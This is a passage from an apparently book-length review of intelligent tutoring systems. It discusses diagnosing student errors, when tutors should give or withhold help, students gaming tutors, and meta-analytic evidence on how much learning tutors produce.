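Misconceptions can also come back after a tutor has apparently removed them. Resnick and Omanson gave children with subtraction bugs unusually thorough remedial teaching, but about four weeks later 60 percent had gone back to their faulty procedures on written problems. VanLehn argues that the new rule does not erase the old one, so the student has two rules for the same situation and may not remember which to use outside the remedial session. A tutor that tested these children at the end of the session would probably have recorded a success.

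Repair theory gives a reason to doubt that naming the bug will help much. If a tutor tells a student to stop taking the smaller digit from the larger, the student still can't borrow and may start writing 0 instead. Explaining how to borrow addresses that gap, whichever repair the student chose.

### Recording the broken principle

Constraint-based modelling, which Stellan Ohlsson proposed in the early 1990s, does without the causes of errors. It stores facts about correct solutions as constraints. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a condition that must then hold. For subtraction without zeros, two of them might be:

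- If the top digit of a column is smaller than the bottom digit, then the student must add ten to it before subtracting.
- If the student has added ten to a column, then the next column to the left must go down by one.

Smaller-From-Larger and Zero-Instead-of-Borrow both violate the first constraint, while Borrow-No-Decrement and Always-Borrow-Left violate the second. The tutor attaches one message to each constraint, so these four bugs produce two messages. Antonija Mitrovic used several hundred constraints of this kind to build SQL-Tutor, the database tutor that waits for the student to submit an answer.

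The developer of such a tutor doesn't have to collect errors, because a bug nobody has seen will still violate a constraint. It also matters less if the student switches from one repair to another. But the tutor can't tell whether a student who violated the second constraint forgot to reduce the tens, never knew to do so, or believes the hundreds should go down instead. And if the developer leaves out a constraint, the tutor will accept solutions that violate it.

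Later versions of the Carnegie Mellon tutors still did a little diagnosis of the causes of students' errors. According to DataShop's *Cognitive Tutor Data*, when a student's input fits a common misconception, such as 5/2 where the answer is 2/5, the tutor can display a message about confusing the numerator and the denominator.

### Diagnosis against reteaching

In 1989, Derek Sleeman and colleagues tested the value of diagnosis in three studies in which human tutors taught high school students to solve linear equations. In one condition, the tutor identified the type of error the student had made and explained why it was wrong. In the other, the tutor ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure again. A control group got no remedial teaching. Both kinds of tutoring worked better than none, but neither worked better than the other, as Nicolson (1992) reports in *Diagnosis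 can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*.

Sleeman's group concluded that, for rule-based procedures like these, ordinary computer-assisted instruction would be as effective as an ITS, but this goes further than their result supports. To reteach the procedure at the line where a student went wrong, the tutor still has to check each line, which distinguishes an ITS from a program that checks only answers. The studies cast doubt only on whether it helps to also find out why the line is wrong.

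Nicolson was not convinced and ran a small experiment with SUMIT, an arithmetic program that could diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. A class of about twenty 9-year-olds took a subtraction test on paper, and Nicolson divided them into two groups with matching scores. Each child then had two half-hour sessions with the program, which diagnosed errors for only one of the groups. On a second paper test, scores had risen by 0.75 SD in the diagnostic group and by 0.30 SD in the other.

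The difference in scores was not statistically significant, though the diagnostic group reduced its bugs by significantly more. A few weak children accounted for most of the effect, including one who went from 5 out of 30 to full marks. Nicolson gives several possible reasons why this result differed from Sleeman's. SUMIT's messages were very short, whereas Sleeman's tutors spent a long time on the error and so had less time to teach the correct method. The stronger children may also have been making slips, which they could correct as soon as they knew something was wrong.

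The comparison has another problem. After an error, the diagnostic version gave specific advice at once. In addition, for example, it might tell a child to remember to add in the 1 carried from the units. The other version said "Bad luck, please try again" and explained the method only after three errors on the same problem, unless the child asked for help. So the diagnostic group also got useful information earlier, and a program that simply stated the next correct step after each error might have done just as well. (The timing of help turns out to matter a good deal in its own right.)

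Human tutors seem to diagnose misconceptions less than one might expect. In a 1987 study, Ralph Putnam observed experienced teachers tutoring children on addition problems and found that they seldom tried to work out the exact cause of an error. They mostly followed a planned sequence of skills and adjusted it when a child had trouble. In a 2004 study, Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong asked tutors what their students understood about blood circulation. The tutors had some success judging which correct ideas a student had learned, but were very poor at detecting the student's false beliefs. These studies make it unlikely that accurate diagnosis explains why human tutoring works, though diagnosis might still help a tutor who was better at it.

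In *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* (1990), John Self advised designers not to diagnose what they couldn't treat, and to ask students for information where possible instead of guessing it. His advice concerns how much detail to put in a student model, and still leaves plenty of room for having one. In *A Review of Student Models Used in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), Pavlik, Brawner and colleagues call a student model essential because the tutor uses it to adapt.

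### Explaining an error or having the student correct it

Language models remove one of the old obstacles, since they can comment on an error that nobody has put in a library. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether such comments help. They recruited 400 American adults online who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. The participants practised on three more problems: a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers and a fence made from materials at different prices. After each attempt they got one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers assigned at random:

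- The correct equation, with no explanation.
- The correct equation, a prepared explanation and a diagram.
- All of that, plus two or three sentences from a language model about the participant's own error.
- A chat with a language model, which withheld the answer and asked leading questions until the participant produced a correct equation. If this hadn't happened after six replies, the model gave the equation and explained it.

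All four groups then took a test without help. It included three harder versions of the practice problems.

| Feedback | Score on the harder versions | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 6.8 |
| Prepared explanation | 48% | 6.8 |
| Personalized explanation | 42% | 7.3 |
| Questions ("Socratic" tutoring) | 54% | 13.3 |

Participants who got personalized explanations did slightly worse than those who got only the prepared one, though the difference could easily be chance. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about -0.44 to 0.12 SD, so the personalized sentences might have helped a little, but probably not much. The groups that got an explanation didn't reliably outperform the group that saw only the correct equation. But they rated their feedback as more helpful, by 0.45 SD, which is another reason not to use students' ratings as a measure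 of learning.

Participants who got the questions scored 0.24 SD higher than the average of the two explanation groups. The researchers had predicted that the questions would bring no benefit and feel like more effort, but these participants also found the session more interesting and less frustrating. With the tutor's help, they corrected 131 of their 206 errors.

In one chat, the tutor's questions helped a participant correct an equation. For a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side of length x, the participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y = 500. When the tutor asked how the gate would change this, the participant went back to the first equation and explained that the side with the gate didn't need a fence. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just 10 feet of it, and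 the participant wrote 2x + 2y - 10 = 500.

The first equation alone did not show why the participant had left out a term. They might have forgotten a side or misread the problem. The tutor asked, as Self had recommended, and learned that the participant believed the gate replaced the whole side. Its next question addressed that belief. A personalized explanation had to be based on the equation, so it could point out the missing term but not the reason for the omission.

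This experiment provides only limited evidence. The advantage of 0.24 SD only just reached statistical significance (p = .048), with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.48. It did not extend to a question about a fence with a missing side or to one that combined several features. Participants took the test immediately after a single session, so the experiment did not measure retention. They were also adults recruited online, who may respond differently from children in a classroom.

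A bigger problem is that the participants who got questions practised for about six minutes longer. The others could have done two or three more problems in that time at their own pace. Asher and colleagues expect that questions would still help students with many gaps more in an equal-time comparison, but have not tested this. The questions also came with a chance to try again, smaller sub-problems and an encouraging tone, any of which might account for the benefit. Among participants who got questions, those who corrected more of their errors did better on the test, but that may be partly because they were more able to begin with.

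### When the cause of an error matters

Sleeman's tutors gained nothing from diagnosis, and Asher's personalized explanations had no detectable benefit, but these results don't show that diagnosis is useless, because in both cases it mainly changed what the tutor explained. The participants who read about their own errors then went on to the same next problem as everyone else, so they had no more opportunity to correct the error than the others.

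Alternatively, a diagnosis may help only if it changes what the tutor does next. A student who writes 245 for 364 - 129 could have either the Smaller-From-Larger bug or the Borrow-No-Decrement bug. The tutor can find out which by setting 52 - 38, because the first bug gives 26 and the second gives 24. The extra problem is worth setting if the tutor would give a student with the first bug a full lesson on borrowing and a student with the second a reminder to take one from the tens. If the tutor can offer only the full lesson, the extra problem is useless as a diagnosis. There is also little point in distinguishing a student who writes 26 from one who writes 20, because both need to learn how to borrow.

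The second reading seems more plausible, and it also explains why tutors could do well without a bug library. VanLehn's list of uses for a student model includes deciding when to move on, when to offer advice and which problem to set. Deciding when to move on requires knowing only whether the student has the skill. The other two decisions often require knowing which piece is missing, but the details of the student's false belief will change them only occasionally, as they did with the gate.

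None of these experiments settles whether diagnosis improves teaching, because none varied the diagnosis while keeping everything else the same. Asher and colleagues point out that developers could write sub-questions for common errors in advance, and suggest comparing these with ones written by a language model. A stricter experiment would give every student sub-questions, a chance to try again, and the same amount of time. Half of the students would get questions chosen to fit their own errors, and the other half would get a fixed sequence. If both halves did equally well on a test a week later, a tutor for that material could leave out the diagnosis.

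## When should a tutor give help and when should it hold back?

A student who has written 6x + 4 - 2 = 16 and then paused may be about to notice the mistake, or may have no idea there is one. Pointing it out could take away the student's chance to find it, but doing nothing could leave the student lost.

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. Help can speed up learning by supplying missing information and sparing the student useless effort, but it can also replace the thinking that would have caused the learning. In a passage reproduced in LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, they place the dilemma at the centre of the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. They don't expect either side to be right, and think researchers should measure how much help works best for a given goal and state of knowledge.

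VanLehn and colleagues (2007) recount an early study of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Wood and Middleton (1975) found that the children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to make the next move. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to do it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The link between tutoring style and learning is a correlation, and it is easier to hold back with a child who is already doing well.

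### Hints that end in the answer

Many tutoring systems leave part of the decision to the student by providing a hint button. Each press brings up a more specific hint. For the first step of 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16, the sequence might be:

- What does the 3 in front of the brackets apply to?
- The 3 multiplies every term inside the brackets.
- Multiply 3 by 2x, then multiply 3 by 4.
- Write 6x + 12 - 2 = 16.

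Designers call the last hint the bottom-out hint. They include it because a student who can't get past one step never gets to practise the later ones. The log looks the same whether a student works out where the 12 came from, which is in effect studying an example, or just copies it and learns nothing about brackets. Designers of the Carnegie Mellon tutors eventually added a delay before the bottom-out hint, and hundreds of schools were using tutors with this delay before researchers had tested whether such delays improve learning.

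### Immediate and delayed feedback

Anderson's group originally expected immediate feedback to work best because, in their theory, students form a new rule from whatever is in working memory while they solve the problem. The standard LISP tutor therefore interrupted at every error, displayed a message, deleted the error and made the student try again.

*The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* (Corbett and Anderson, 1990) compared this with three other versions. One put errors in bold type and let the student decide what to do about them. Another checked the code only when the student asked. The last gave no advice, though students could run their code to see whether it worked. Each of the 55 students in the class used one version for two lessons and then took a test on paper.

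| Version | Steps right at first use of a rule | Test score | "How well did you learn?" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 83% | 55% | 5.4 |
| Errors in bold | 62% | 75% | 4.6 |
| Feedback on demand | 59% | 75% | 5.4 |
| No tutor | 59% | 70% | 5.8 |

Students with immediate correction looked much better during practice but scored lower on the test. The lower score is weak evidence that immediate correction did harm, because the differences were not statistically significant and dropouts had left the groups poorly matched. These students also took longer on each step, perhaps because they were trying to avoid being interrupted.

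Students without a tutor had nobody pointing out their mistakes, and they thought they had learned the most. Their ratings were the least accurate, correlating only 0.24 with their test scores, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 in the other groups.

These were easy lessons, which most students could finish without help. A longer comparison ran for five lessons, up to the difficult topic of recursion. The three groups with feedback averaged 55, 55 and 58 percent on the tests, while the group without a tutor averaged 43 percent. Students without a tutor took about three times as long as those with immediate correction, and still failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, also found that immediate feedback was fastest and that the three tutored groups did equally well on tests. So the timing of feedback affected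 how long students took, but what they learned seems to have depended on which exercises they solved and understood.

Explanations had a similar effect in another LISP experiment. Students who got an explanation of each error corrected 65 percent of their errors at the first attempt, compared with 38 percent for students who were told only that something was wrong. On the final exam, the first group scored 76 percent and the second 80 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

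The best argument for delaying help is that students can't practise finding their own errors if the tutor always finds them first. In one comparison of programming students, those with a tutor finished problems faster than those who worked by discovery and understood the language equally well, but they were worse at detecting bugs. Santosh Mathan and Koedinger built a spreadsheet tutor that let students enter a faulty formula, copy it into other cells and look at the results. It stepped in only if they didn't notice the problem. These students learned more than students whom the tutor corrected at once. In *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues treat this approach as support for metacognition, meaning a student's monitoring of their own thinking.

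Waiting for students to ask is a poor way to delay feedback, though. In the two-lesson experiment, only 3 of the 11 students with feedback on demand ever asked the tutor to check their code.

### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or less accurate but improve performance later. For example, in a study published in 2007, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids, such as a wedge and a spheroid. One group practised one kind of solid at a time, while the other worked on all four in mixed order.

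| Order of practice | Correct during practice | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One solid at a time | 89% | 20% |
| Mixed | 60% | 63% |

A student who has just calculated the volumes of three wedges knows which formula to use on the fourth before reading the question. On the test, students had to work out which formula went with which solid, and only the mixed group had practised this. The experiment was small, but the reversal between practice and test results was very large. A tutor that ordered its problems to maximize correct answers during practice would have chosen the order that led to lower test scores.

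Mixing up the problems was a "desirable" difficulty for Rohrer and Taylor's students because they had read how to find each volume before they practised and therefore had something to recall. It would not have helped a student who had never seen the formulas.

### Worked examples for beginners

Beginners often learn more by studying a solution than by looking for one. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper gave some algebra students worked examples, each followed by a similar problem, while other students solved all the problems themselves. The students with examples finished the practice faster. On the test, they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

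Sweller's explanation is that searching for a solution uses up working memory. A beginner trying to solve 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 has to keep track of the current line, the goal and the moves already tried, which leaves little attention for noticing that brackets are a cue to distribute. A worked example frees up attention for this because the beginner doesn't have to search for the steps.

Sweller and Cooper's comparison students had no tutor. In three later studies, students who alternated between worked examples and tutored problems learned no more than students who did only tutored problems, though they needed less time. The examples probably didn't increase learning because a tutor's hints already prevent much of the useless searching.

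The advantage of examples also disappears as students learn. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) followed trade apprentices through training and found that they learned more from worked examples at first, but more from solving problems once they had gained experience. An experienced student gains little from reading steps they could have produced, and misses the practice of producing them. So always giving these apprentices examples would have been right in the early sessions but wrong in the later ones.

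### Gaming the system

Students can also get more help than the designer intended. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways students extracted answers from the Carnegie Mellon tutors. Some clicked quickly through the hints until they reached the answer. Others entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticked every box in a multiple-choice question, until the tutor accepted something. The researchers called this "gaming the system". According to Baker's *Gaming the System*, the first report of it dates from 1973 and concerned a teaching program on a teletype.

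Baker and Angela Wagner observed 70 students in five middle-school classes during a two-day unit on scatterplots. They watched each student about eight times, for 20 seconds at a time, while appearing to look at somebody else. They saw 24 percent of the students game the system at least once, though gaming took up only 3 percent of the time. The true share of students was probably higher, because one who gamed 3 percent of the time would have had only about a one in five chance of being seen doing it. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) gives a range of 10 to 40 percent of students across several systems.

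Gaming was more closely related to poor results than other ways of wasting time were. Its correlation with the final test score was -0.38, compared with -0.19 for off-task chatting, which took up nearly four times as much class time. The correlation for gaming was still -0.34 after the researchers controlled for earlier test scores.

Students who often gamed the tutor also knew less to begin with, so gaming could be just a symptom of not understanding the material. To check this, Baker and colleagues compared the eight students who gamed most with 24 who never gamed and had started with similarly low scores. The gaming students' test scores rose from 8 to 44 percent, while the others' rose from 7 to 68 percent. The gap is large but, with only eight gaming students, not quite statistically significant (p = 0.10). Something else, such as frustration, could also have caused both the gaming and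 the low scores. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that gaming is associated more with frustration than with general disengagement, and that it predicts lower state test scores and lower college enrolment.

It's hard to get students to stop gaming a tutor by telling them to stop. Baker recalls that when a teacher asked a student to stop, the student typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. A language-model tutor can make gaming even easier because students can just ask for the answer, as many did in a Turkish trial of two GPT-4 tutors.

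### Wheel spinning

Under mastery learning, gaming doesn't necessarily get a student through the unit. Since requests for help usually count as wrong answers, the tutor keeps setting more problems. Students who don't game can also get stuck. Researchers call this wheel spinning, after a car stuck in snow.

Wheel spinning usually means failing to master a skill after 10 opportunities to practise it. This happened in about 31 percent of student-skill pairs in data from an algebra tutor and 38 percent in data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Students who didn't master a skill quickly were likely to keep struggling and probably never mastered it.

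The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. If mastery means three right answers in a row, a student with a 50 percent chance of getting each problem right has a 49 percent chance of not reaching mastery within 10 problems. So some students who reach the cut-off are making progress and need only a few more problems. Researchers have built programs to distinguish them from students who are stuck, but the most accurate version used data from the first nine problems, by which time a stuck student has wasted most of the practice.

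Rodrigo and Beck (2016), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, found wheel spinning among 116 students in the Philippines as well. They also examined Scooter the Tutor, a cartoon dog that showed displeasure when a student gamed the system, and set extra exercises on the steps the student had skipped. Scooter had no detectable effect on wheel spinning. This makes sense if many of these students were stuck because they lacked some earlier piece of knowledge. They would then have needed to learn that piece, perhaps from a teacher, and more problems of the same kind were unlikely to teach it.

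### Coaching students to use help

A tutor could teach students who ask for too much or too little help to ask better. The Help Tutor, which Ido Roll, Aleven and colleagues added to a commercial geometry tutor, did this with rules about good help-seeking. It suggested a hint to students who kept making errors without asking for one, told students to slow down if they clicked through hints too fast to read them, and suggested that students who asked for help on a familiar step try it alone.

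*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports two classroom studies. In the first, with 58 students, the Help Tutor improved how students used help while it was running. In the second, with 67 students, the support group also got lessons on help-seeking and practice in judging their own knowledge. The improvement carried over to new geometry units during the following month, after the researchers had switched off the coaching.

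But the coached students did not learn more geometry or seek help better on a paper test, although they could describe good help-seeking more accurately. This is disappointing, because better habits that last a month should affect what students learn. The Help Tutor's rules may have described tidy behaviour more than useful behaviour. The correlation between gaming and low scores could lead to the same mistake, since a program could reduce gaming without teaching students more about scatterplots.

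### Choosing the amount of help

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the right choice can depend on the learner state. Suppose a tutor can either set a problem without help or show a worked example. Solving the problem alone takes one minute and is worth 3 units of learning. Failing takes four minutes and is worth 0.5. Studying the example takes one minute and is worth 1 unit. If p is the chance that the student will solve the problem, the expected learning per minute from setting it is:

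- [3p + 0.5(1 - p)] / [p + 4(1 - p)]

This beats the example's 1 unit per minute when p is above 0.64. Knowledge tracing can supply p. With the parameters used earlier for distribution, the results are:

| Estimate that the student knows the rule | Chance of solving alone | Learning per minute, problem | Learning per minute, example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (at the start) | 0.41 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.69 (after one right answer) | 0.68 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
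| 0.92 (after two right answers) | 0.84 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

So this tutor should start with an example and switch to problems after the first right answer. It would waste a beginner's time if it always withheld help, and it would hold back a student who could almost solve the problems alone if it always explained. The best time to switch depends on the numbers. For instance, losing four minutes to a failed attempt matters more when the lesson ends in five minutes than when the student is working at home.

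The value of a tutor's help would have to be measured with tests that students take later without help, because correct answers during practice would overstate it.

The estimate of p can also be wrong, so a tutor needs a way to change course. The Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment, for example, gave the answer after six replies. A developer who trains a tutor with penalties for revealing answers needs a similar exception. Otherwise, the tutor may keep asking questions when a student has been stuck for ten problems and needs the rule explained.

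## How much did students learn from intelligent tutoring systems?

According to Kulik and Fletcher, people who worked on tutoring expected for many years that computer-assisted instruction would raise test scores by about 0.3 SD, an ITS by about 1 SD and a human tutor by 2 SD. These effects would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, 84th and 98th, respectively. The estimate for computer-assisted instruction has held up. The other two rested on a few small studies, and later reviewers have mostly found much smaller effects for both.

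### Bloom's two standard deviations

The figure of 2 SD comes from a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom took it from the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* describes their experiments in detail. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary classes, mastery learning classes, or a tutor. The younger pupils learned probability and the older ones learned cartography. After three weeks, the pupils with tutors outscored those in ordinary classes by about 2 SD on a test.

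These experiments were small but well designed, and the tutored pupils learned a lot. But they also got corrections and retests that the ordinary classes didn't. Everyone took a quiz at the end of each unit. A tutored pupil who scored below 80 percent in Anania's study, or below 90 percent in Burke's, went over the mistakes and took a second quiz with new questions. Bloom wrote that tutored pupils needed very little of this corrective work, but in Anania's experiment their scores rose between the first and second quizzes by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. According to Burke, the corrections and retests also gave tutored pupils about an extra hour of teaching a week.

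The mastery learning classes had corrections and retests but no tutors, so their scores help separate the effect of mastery learning from that of tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher put the gain from mastery learning at 1.2 SD and the further gain from adding undergraduate tutors at 0.8 SD. Education Next puts them at 1.1 and 0.9. By either estimate, more than half of Bloom's effect came from mastery learning, which a teacher can use with a whole class. Neither student tested tutoring without the mastery procedure, so nobody knows what the tutors would have achieved alone.

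Even 0.8 SD is high for human tutoring, but several features of the experiments raised it. The topics were new to the pupils, the test covered only those three weeks, the tutors had special training, and tutoring replaced the class instead of supplementing it. A 1982 review found an average effect of 0.84 SD for human tutoring when researchers wrote their own narrow tests and 0.27 SD when they used standardized ones. Bloom's tutors therefore did about as well as other tutors on tests of the same kind. A 2020 review of 96 tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.37 SD, and no study reached 2 SD.

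### The interaction plateau

VanLehn reviewed the evidence on computer and human tutors in 2011, and sorted them by how closely they follow the student's work: by answers, by steps, or down to the reasoning behind a step ("substep-based"). VanLehn compared each type with no tutoring, which usually meant ordinary teaching or study without a tutor:

| Type of tutoring | Number of comparisons | Average effect |
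|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 165 | 0.31 SD |
| Step-based | 28 | 0.76 SD |
| Substep-based | 26 | 0.40 SD |
| Human | 10 | 0.79 SD |

VanLehn concluded that tutoring is more effective when it responds to each step of a student's work rather than only the final answer, but that more detailed interaction adds no further benefit, a pattern he called the interaction plateau. If he is right, a tutor that can discuss a student's reasoning teaches no more than one that marks each line and offers hints. One plausible reason is that students who know which line is wrong can often work out the rest themselves. The plateau would be a problem for language-model tutors, because conversation is the most obvious thing they add.

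The averages in the table don't look much like a plateau, since substep-based tutors come out far below step-based ones. VanLehn's case depends on experiments that compared two types of tutor directly. In 11 such comparisons, substep-based tutors did better than step-based ones by an average of 0.16 SD, though none of the differences was statistically reliable. Human tutors did better than step-based tutors by 0.21 SD in ten comparisons, three of them reliable, and slightly worse than substep-based tutors in five. Substep-based tutors therefore look a little better than step-based ones in direct comparisons but much worse when each is compared with no tutoring, so the studies of the two types must have used different kinds of control groups.

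Kulik and Fletcher confirmed this. Many experiments on substep-based tutors gave the comparison students a text with the same explanations as the tutor's dialogues, or a recording of another student's session. VanLehn had counted these comparison groups as "no tutoring". When Kulik and Fletcher kept only the evaluations that compared a tutor with conventional teaching, the average was 0.60 SD for step-based tutors, in 41 evaluations, and 0.63 SD for substep-based tutors, in nine. The two averages are nearly equal, as VanLehn predicted, but nine evaluations are not many, and they covered different subjects from the other 41.

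There is less evidence at the two ends of the plateau. Only two of VanLehn's comparisons set a step-based tutor directly against an answer-based one, with an average difference of 0.40 SD. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, Ma's 2017 thesis, includes a meta-analysis of 107 comparisons and 14,321 participants that Ma and colleagues had published in 2014. Across the 15 comparisons with other kinds of computer-based instruction, students using an ITS did 0.57 SD better, which supports the idea that it matters whether a tutor follows students' steps.

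The ITSs in Ma's data did 0.11 SD worse than individual human tutors, with a confidence interval from -0.31 to 0.10. In a 2014 review of college studies, Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and Harris Cooper found a deficit of 0.25 SD. Human tutors may well keep an advantage, but it is far smaller than the full standard deviation people once expected.

Ma also found that ITSs averaged 0.40 SD whether or not they modelled students' misconceptions. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of tutors differed in many other ways, but it fits the weak results for diagnosis in Sleeman's and Nicolson's experiments.

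### What the comparison students were doing

Kulik and Fletcher set aside experiments that compared a tutor with a well-written text containing the tutor's explanations. In the six reports of this kind, students with the tutor did only 0.18 SD better on average. In four physics experiments, students who talked with a tutor did just 0.14 SD better than students who read the prepared text.

So much of what an ITS provides may be preparation. Its developers have worked out what students need to know, which problems require that knowledge and which explanations answer the usual questions. Few teachers have time to do this for every lesson. The resulting text could also have been used in a textbook, and Ma suggests that such planning may contribute as much to the benefits of ITSs as anything specific to the tutors.

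The measured effect of ITSs varies with the comparison group in every review that reports results separately by group. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review of college studies, ITSs raised scores by 0.86 SD compared with no instruction and by 0.37 SD compared with conventional instruction. A developer can therefore report a larger effect by comparing a tutor with no instruction.

Practising the same problems on paper may be the hardest alternative for a tutor to beat. When 97 middle-school students practised linear graphs both with a tutor and on paper, they completed more than twice as many correct steps with the tutor but did not learn more from it. The researchers had expected tutors to be effective because of this extra correct practice, and the practice records alone would have supported that expectation.

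### Two kinds of test

Kulik and Fletcher found about 550 reports that might qualify for their meta-analysis and kept 50. Students with an ITS outscored the comparison students in 46 of these, and the median effect was 0.66 SD. But the averages depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written locally, by researchers or teachers | 38 | 0.73 SD |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 SD |
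| Standardized | 9 | 0.13 SD |

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the type of test caused the difference. The evaluations with standardized tests were mostly large trials of Cognitive Tutor, the commercial successor to the Carnegie Mellon algebra tutor, in school mathematics. Raising scores may be harder in hundreds of ordinary classrooms than in a laboratory. In the same 50 evaluations, the average effect was 0.78 SD in studies with up to 80 participants and 0.30 SD in those with more than 250.

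A few studies gave both kinds of test to students of the same tutor, which removes most of these doubts. In 1997, Koedinger and colleagues tested an early version of the algebra tutor and found effects of 0.99 SD on their own problem-solving tests and 0.36 SD on standardized ones. Corbett found effects of 0.71 and 0.18 SD with seventh-graders, and 0.28 and 0.13 SD in a later study of pre-algebra. The effect was smaller on the standardized tests in all three studies.

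There are two explanations for it, with opposite implications for how good the tutors are. One is that researchers' own tests suit the tutor too well. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations in which the test reused questions from the teaching materials, but a test can resemble the tutor's problems without copying them. A student who has spent months filling in the tutor's tables of times and costs will find a similar table on the test familiar, so the student's advantage comes partly from knowing how the tutor presents algebra as well as from knowing algebra.

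Kulik and Fletcher favour the other explanation, that standardized tests miss much of what the tutor taught. They argue that Cognitive Tutor was designed to teach problem solving, while the multiple-choice tests emphasized recognizing a right answer. Standardized tests are also broad, so a gain on one topic has little effect on the total score. Suppose that five of the 50 questions on such a test involve brackets, and that a tutor raises the average number right on those five from three to four. If the SD of the total score is 10 questions, the effect on the whole test is 0.10 SD. If the SD on the five questions alone is 1.3, a separate test of just those five would show an effect of 0.77 SD for the same amount of learning.

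This dilution is a good explanation for small gains on a standardized test if the tutor taught only one unit, but a much weaker one if students used the tutor all year and the test covers that year's course.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by looking at individual questions. If dilution is the explanation, students should gain clearly on the standardized test's questions about brackets, whereas if they merely got used to the tutor's format, they should gain little even there. Sales, Prihar and colleagues did this kind of analysis in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, using data from trials of Cognitive Tutor and ASSISTments. The effects of both programs varied between test problems, so an average for the whole test hides what students learned and what they did not.

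Ma's results complicate the picture. A meta-analyst can let the largest studies dominate the average, or can weight studies more evenly on the assumption that the true effect differs between settings. With the more even weighting, Ma found no gap at all: the average was 0.41 SD in 62 comparisons with researchers' tests and 0.42 SD in 19 with standardized ones. With the weight on the large studies, the averages were 0.40 and 0.27. The low scores on standardized tests therefore seem to come disproportionately from large studies. (Ma's data also list five identical results for the physics tutor Andes under two different publications. This looks like double counting, but removing one set would hardly change the overall average.)

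These results suggest that the type of test affects measured gains, since the effect appears within single studies, but that the gap between Kulik and Fletcher's 0.73 and 0.13 exaggerates this effect. Part of the gap is due to the size and difficulty of school trials.

A locally written test isn't necessarily easy. The largest effects in Kulik and Fletcher's data came from the Digital Tutor, which the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned to train Navy information technology technicians. In one evaluation, 12 sailors who had spent 16 weeks with the tutor competed against 12 who had spent 35 weeks in the standard course. They took a four-hour written test, each faced a review board for half an hour, and handled real requests for help from ships. The average effect was 3.18 SD. An earlier evaluation of an eight-week version found an effect of 1.97 SD. These were adults in full-time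 training with a tutor built for their job, so the results are weak evidence about schools, but they show that Bloom's 2 SD is achievable.

### School mathematics

Developers have sold most ITSs for school mathematics, where the results have been weakest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) combined 31 comparisons of ITSs with regular classroom teaching. The average effect was between 0.01 and 0.09 SD, depending on the statistical method. It was 0.19 SD on grades and tests tied to the course, and 0.02 SD on standardized tests.

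Kulik and Fletcher object that many of the programs in this review were not really ITSs, because they responded only to answers. They also object to some of the control groups. In three studies, the tutored and comparison students already differed by 0.76 to 1.09 SD at the start. Using stricter criteria, Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.40 SD across 18 studies of school mathematics.

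The two reviews disagree less than they appear to, and mostly about local tests. Of Kulik and Fletcher's 18 studies, the eight that used only standardized tests found an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Both reviews therefore imply that these programs raised standardized mathematics scores by 0.10 standard deviations or less.

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also found that programs did better in short studies. The average effect was 0.26 SD in studies lasting less than a school year and -0.01 SD in studies lasting a year or more. Novelty could explain this, since students may work harder with a new program for the first few weeks. The timing of the test could also explain it, since gains can fade. With a biology tutor from the University of Memphis, students' advantage was 0.71 SD straight after the sessions and 0.36 SD one to two weeks later. The advantage from human tutoring also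 faded over the same period, from 0.66 to 0.39 SD. A study that tests students on the last day of a two-week unit will not detect this fading.

Publication bias may also have affected these results. Studies in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.30 SD, compared with -0.01 SD for government reports, dissertations and other unpublished work. Researchers find it easier to publish successful results, but the unpublished reports also included some of the largest and longest trials.

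### Cognitive Tutor in ordinary schools

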